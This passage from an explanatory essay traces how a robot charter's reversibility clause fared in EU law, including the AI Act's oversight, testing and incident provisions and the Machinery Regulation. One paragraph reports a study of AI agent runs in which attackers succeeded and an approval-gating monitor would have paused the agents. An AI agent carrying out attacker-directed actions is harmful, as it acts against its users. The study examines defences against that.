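The licence for designers forbids engineers to deploy a robot without safeguarding the reversibility of its operation. The weaker claim about control suggests a workable version of this rule for robots whose useful work is irreversible. The engineer would list the irreversible actions the robot's purpose requires, and someone with the authority to approve them would do so in advance. Any other action would have to be reversible or wait for approval. The robot would also need a stop function that works partway through a task.

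This resembles the safety module Gavšin designed. He describes a user's choice to use a robotic vacuum cleaner as an informed decision to accept its irreversible work.

Authorisation in advance matters because asking for approval every time interrupts users often. Waghmare and Sufi took 2,158 recorded runs of AI agents and counted how often their system would have paused for approval. In the 1,209 runs without an attack, it would have paused 1,904 times. Of the 770 attack-free runs that originally succeeded, only 119 would have finished without a pause. A cruder rule that required approval before any change, reversible or not, would have paused 1,895 times, so sorting actions by reversibility didn't reduce interruptions.

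In 29 runs, Waghmare and Sufi could link an attacker's success to a particular action by the agent. Their system would have paused at that action in all 29 runs, while the cruder rule would have paused in 18. In the other 11, their system would have paused only because it treats a visit to a web page as a possible data leak. The runs all came from a single older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and replaying them can't show whether people would have refused the action when asked.

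A surgeon doesn't need such prompts, because moving the instrument is already a decision to cut. The user of a robot that works alone has to decide beforehand, so they must know which of the robot's actions are permanent. The Charter's reversibility model would hold much of this information, but the Charter says only that the model "tells the robot" and doesn't require anyone to tell the user.

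## What became of the principle in EU law?

EU law on artificial intelligence now has several rules about reversing things, but none requires a robot to be able to undo its physical actions. The closest are in the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. A Commission reply, a set of ethics guidelines and another Parliament resolution came before the Act.

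### The Commission's reply

On 16 May 2017 the Commission published a paper answering the 2017 resolution. This may be the response that Parltrack lists as SP(2017)310. According to the National Law Review, the Commission used the paper to announce research funding, schemes to certify and insure self-driving cars, and work that would affect EU law on product safety and liability. These plans follow the body of the resolution, which addresses who pays after an accident. No Commission proposal since then would have made the Charter itself law.

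### Fallback plans and human oversight

The Commission took up the ethics of AI separately. In 2018 it appointed an expert group, which published the Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI in April 2019. Like the Charter, the guidelines are voluntary. They set seven requirements, which do not include reversibility.

Two of the seven requirements are similar to the reversibility principle. Under "human agency and oversight", the group described several degrees of human involvement, from a person who can intervene in every decision to one who supervises the whole system and decides when to use it. Under "technical robustness and safety", it asked for a fallback plan, such as having the system switch from a statistical method to fixed rules or ask a human operator before continuing. The accompanying checklist includes a question for developers about a stop button or another way to abort an operation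 safely.

A fallback plan gives a person the chance to intervene before a mistake becomes permanent. For example, a cleaning robot that can't tell whether the object ahead is a vase can wait for its owner to look. The plan is no help once the vase is broken, but preventing a mistake is arguably more useful than being able to reverse it.

On 20 October 2020 the Parliament adopted another request for legislation, on the ethical aspects of AI and robotics (2020/2012(INL)). Its annex contained a complete draft regulation instead of a charter. The draft required that people be able to regain full control of a high-risk technology when needed, including by altering or halting it, and that there be a fallback plan.

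One provision of the draft came closer to the reversibility clause. If a system no longer met the safety requirements, it had to be possible to disable the functions concerned and return to an earlier state in which they worked safely. This would restore only the system itself. The owner of a delivery robot could reinstall last month's software after a faulty update, but that wouldn't repair the parcels the robot had crushed. The Charter's undo function was meant for the user's work, and the Parliament didn't repeat it.

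### What an overseer can reverse

The AI Act bans some uses of AI and places its strictest duties on high-risk AI systems. Some systems are high-risk because they are used for a purpose listed in Annex III, such as selecting job applicants. Others are high-risk because they are part of a product that EU safety law already covers, such as a medical device.

Article 14 is about human oversight. The provider, usually the company that develops the system, must supply it so that the people assigned to oversee it can do five things. The fourth, in paragraph 4(d), is to decide not to use the system or to "otherwise disregard, override or reverse the output". The fifth, in paragraph 4(e), is to intervene in its operation or halt it "in a safe state", with a stop button or something similar. The European Commission's *Article 14* gives this wording as of 27 July 2026.

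Paragraph 4(d) covers outputs, which in the European Commission's *Article 3* include predictions, content, recommendations and decisions "that can influence physical or virtual environments". An output is therefore distinct from its influence on the surroundings, and the overseer can reverse only the output. If an AI system at a waterworks adds too much chlorine, the overseer can reverse the decision so that dosing returns to normal, but the system doesn't have to be able to remove the chlorine already in the pipes.

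Reversing an output comes closer to undoing its effect when the decision is on paper. An official can grant a benefit that the system wrongly refused, although by then the claimant may have missed a rent payment. The distinction between output and effect is harder to apply to a robot. The decision to move an arm is an output and the movement is presumably its effect, so "reversing the output" might mean sending the arm back, or only cancelling a command that the arm has already carried out.

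Even the power over outputs is qualified, because the provider must enable it "as appropriate and proportionate" and reversing is the last of several options joined by "or". A provider whose system produces outputs that nobody can reverse could argue that letting the overseer disregard them in time is enough. That reading seems sensible for a system that gives advice, but not for one that acts on its own decisions.

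The stop function in paragraph 4(e) is better than the Charter's kill switch because the system has to end up in a safe state. A robot lifting a patient out of bed isn't safe if it freezes halfway, so it may have to lower her first. But the stop function still only prevents further harm.

Under the Charter, users would be able to undo a robot's actions. Article 14 of the AI Act is instead written for deployers, a term that excludes anyone who uses a system for a personal, non-professional activity. A hospital that uses a robot is a deployer, but someone who uses one privately at home is not. The wording of Article 14(4) therefore gives the home user no power to reverse anything the robot does, even if it is a high-risk AI system.

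Article 14(5) bars deployers of remote biometric identification, which includes recognising people's faces at a distance, from acting on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. This is a sound safeguard against actions that nobody can fully undo, such as detaining the wrong person. However, EU or national law can exempt law enforcement and border control, the users most likely to detain someone, where the double check would be disproportionate.

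### Reversibility as a measure of risk

The Commission can add uses to Annex III if they fall within an area already listed there and are at least as risky as the existing uses. Paragraph 2 of artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 7*, an unofficial copy of the provision, lists eleven criteria for judging the risk. Criterion (i) is how far the outcome is "easily corrigible or reversible", given the technical means available.

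Under this criterion, the Commission only weighs how reversible the outcomes already are. Nobody has to make them reversible, and a provider who built a good way to undo them could at most help keep that kind of system off the list.

The criterion probably makes less difference than it seems to. It adds that outcomes with an adverse impact on health, safety or fundamental rights "shall not be considered to be easily corrigible or reversible". But uses are put on the list because of these same kinds of harm, so the harms that matter most always count as not easily reversible. The criterion can still distinguish systems whose mistakes somebody normally catches before they hurt anyone from systems whose mistakes take effect at once.

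The rule does block the bad argument that wrongly refusing someone asylum is a minor risk because a court can correct it on appeal. Similarly, under criterion (k), the Commission must consider what redress EU law already provides, but leave out claims for damages.

### Tests that someone can reverse

The Act's firmest rule on reversibility applies to tests. Providers may test a high-risk AI system in real-world conditions before putting it on the market only if they meet a list of requirements. The last of these, in Article 60(4)(k), is that the system's predictions, recommendations or decisions "can be effectively reversed and disregarded".

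This is stricter than Article 14, because the outputs must be both reversible and possible to disregard, without any qualification about proportionality. The provider must ensure that this condition is met. The Act doesn't specify who reverses the outputs, though paragraph 4(j) requires suitably qualified people to oversee the test. The European Commission's *Recital 141* presents the condition as an additional safeguard, alongside the limits on how long a test can last. A test can last up to six months, with one possible extension of another six, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 60*.

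The condition suits a test of software that ranks job applicants, because the employer can ignore the ranking or reconsider a rejection. Like Article 14, it covers decisions but not their effects. Test participants can also withdraw at any time and request the deletion of their personal data, but their withdrawal "shall not affect the activities already carried out".

In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the digital omnibus on AI, amended the AI Act to open this kind of testing to more products. It extended Article 60 to medical devices and other products in Section A of Annex I, with condition (k) unchanged. It also added a separate Article 60a for products in Section B, which now includes machinery. Member states that allow tests under Article 60a must apply conditions (d) to (j) of Article 60, but not (k).

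As a result, the robots that the Charter was written for are now outside the one provision that makes reversibility a condition. A company can test software that shortlists job applicants only if someone can reverse its decisions, but the AI Act imposes no such duty on a company testing an AI-controlled machine under Article 60a. The recitals don't explain the omission. Perhaps the legislators thought that reversing a decision achieves little once a machine has moved. A member state could still add the condition, since its rules must ensure a high level of protection for health and safety.

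### Irreversible disruption

The word "irreversible" also appears in the Act's definition of a serious incident, Article 3(49), which the European Commission (2025) quotes in its draft guidance on reporting. As DLA Piper (2025) sets out, an incident is serious if it leads to any of the following:

- a person's death or serious harm to their health
- "a serious and irreversible disruption" of the management or operation of critical infrastructure
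- a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

Under artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*, providers of high-risk AI systems must report serious incidents to the authorities.

Unlike Articles 14 and 60, this provision is about physical and operational effects, but again nobody has to be able to reverse them. Only disruption of infrastructure has to be irreversible to be reportable, so the word narrows the duty to report. If an AI system blacks out a city for a night and engineers restore the power by morning, the provider could say the disruption was reversible. It would still have to report the blackout if somebody died or equipment was badly damaged. Since nearly every outage ends, a literal reading would leave very little to report under this heading.

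### The Machinery Regulation

Many robots legally count as machines, and the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 will cover them from 20 January 2027, when it replaces an older directive. Its safety requirements mostly concern preventing injury and stopping machines safely. Most machines need an emergency stop. For autonomous mobile machinery, such as a driverless tractor, a supervisor must be able to stop and restart the machine remotely, or move it to a safe position.

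The emergency stop requirement goes slightly further. Where necessary, the stop must trigger protective movements, such as opening rollers to free a trapped hand. This is the closest the Regulation comes to requiring a machine to physically undo an action, though the purpose is to limit injury, not to restore anybody's work.

The other requirement is that a machine whose behaviour changes as it learns must be correctable at all times, so that it remains safe. As in the Parliament's 2020 draft, the correction applies to the machine, not to its past actions. If a welding robot has learned an unsafe behaviour, somebody must be able to correct it, but the robot doesn't have to be able to take apart the seams it has already welded.

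The table compares these rules with the reversibility clause:

| Provision | Who can reverse, or must act | What it concerns | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charter, reversibility clause | The robot's user can undo | The robot's last action or a sequence of actions | Voluntary |
| AI Act, Article 14(4)(d) | The overseer can reverse | An output | Postponed |
| AI Act, Article 14(4)(e) | The overseer can stop | The system's operation | Postponed |
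| AI Act, Article 7(2)(i) | The Commission weighs reversibility | An outcome | Postponed |
| AI Act, Article 60(4)(k) | The provider ensures that reversal is possible | Predictions, recommendations or decisions in a test | Applies |
| AI Act, Article 3(49) | The provider reports (Article 73) | Disruption of critical infrastructure | Applies |
| Machinery Regulation | An operator or supervisor can stop the machine | Mainly the machine's movement | Applies from 20 January 2027 |

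### Similar wording, but no proven descent

None of this proves that the Charter influenced the AI Act. The clause copies wording from the 2007 robotics paper, but the four provisions of the AI Act share no phrase with the clause. They don't mention a reversibility model or make reversibility a condition of controllability. Judges and officials routinely reverse decisions, so the drafters could easily have used the word without drawing on a robotics paper.

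The Parliament's 2020 resolution cites the 2017 one, and when the Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, it stated that the proposal took the 2020 resolution into account. The proposal already included the overseer's power to reverse an output, the reversibility criterion for new high-risk uses and the reference to irreversible disruption of infrastructure. Negotiators later added the condition for real-world tests.

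That record is evidence that the Commission was responding to the Parliament, but not that anyone carried the reversibility clause forward. The 2020 draft had itself replaced the clause with oversight, fallback plans and a return to safe settings. Unless the 2021 proposal or its impact assessment turns out to cite the Charter, there is no good reason to attribute any of the later rules to the clause.

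### What applies in December 2026

The digital omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before most of the rules for high-risk AI systems were due to apply. The European Union postponed them because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. Articles 7 and 14 now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The Commission had wanted the start date to depend on the standards being ready, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), but the Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, insisted on fixed dates.

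As of December 2026, no provider has to give an overseer the power to reverse an output. The definition of a serious incident has applied since 2 February 2025, and the rules on real-world tests and on reporting incidents have applied since 2 August 2026. But the reporting duty falls on providers of high-risk AI systems, and the article that determines which systems are high-risk is among those postponed, so it's not clear that anyone has to report yet.

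Article 14 will not apply to some systems even after the new dates. If a provider has lawfully sold one unit of a model before the rules apply, it can keep selling identical units without complying, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. Systems intended for use by public authorities, however, must comply by 2 August 2030.

Besides changing the dates, the omnibus affected robots by moving machinery from Section A to Section B. High-risk AI in machinery had been due to come directly under Article 14, but now only a handful of the Act's articles apply to it directly, and Article 14 isn't one of them. Cuatrecasas reports that the Parliament had wanted to move all the product laws in Section A to Section B, which would have meant that Article 14 didn't apply directly to AI in medical devices and toys either.

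The Commission must add requirements for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation, and they must apply by 2 August 2028. They must reflect the "relevant requirements" of the AI Act, including those on human oversight, and give a consistent level of protection. They will surely include the stop function, since machinery law already has one. The Commission's wording of the requirements will determine whether anyone overseeing a robot also has a right to reverse its output.

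Many robots won't be covered anyway. The omnibus also specifies that AI used only for convenience, automation or better performance is not a safety component unless its failure would endanger health and safety. The software that plans a robotic vacuum cleaner's route would therefore probably not qualify as high-risk, even though the 2007 rule was designed for machines like these vacuum cleaners, which move around a room and push things they can't put back.
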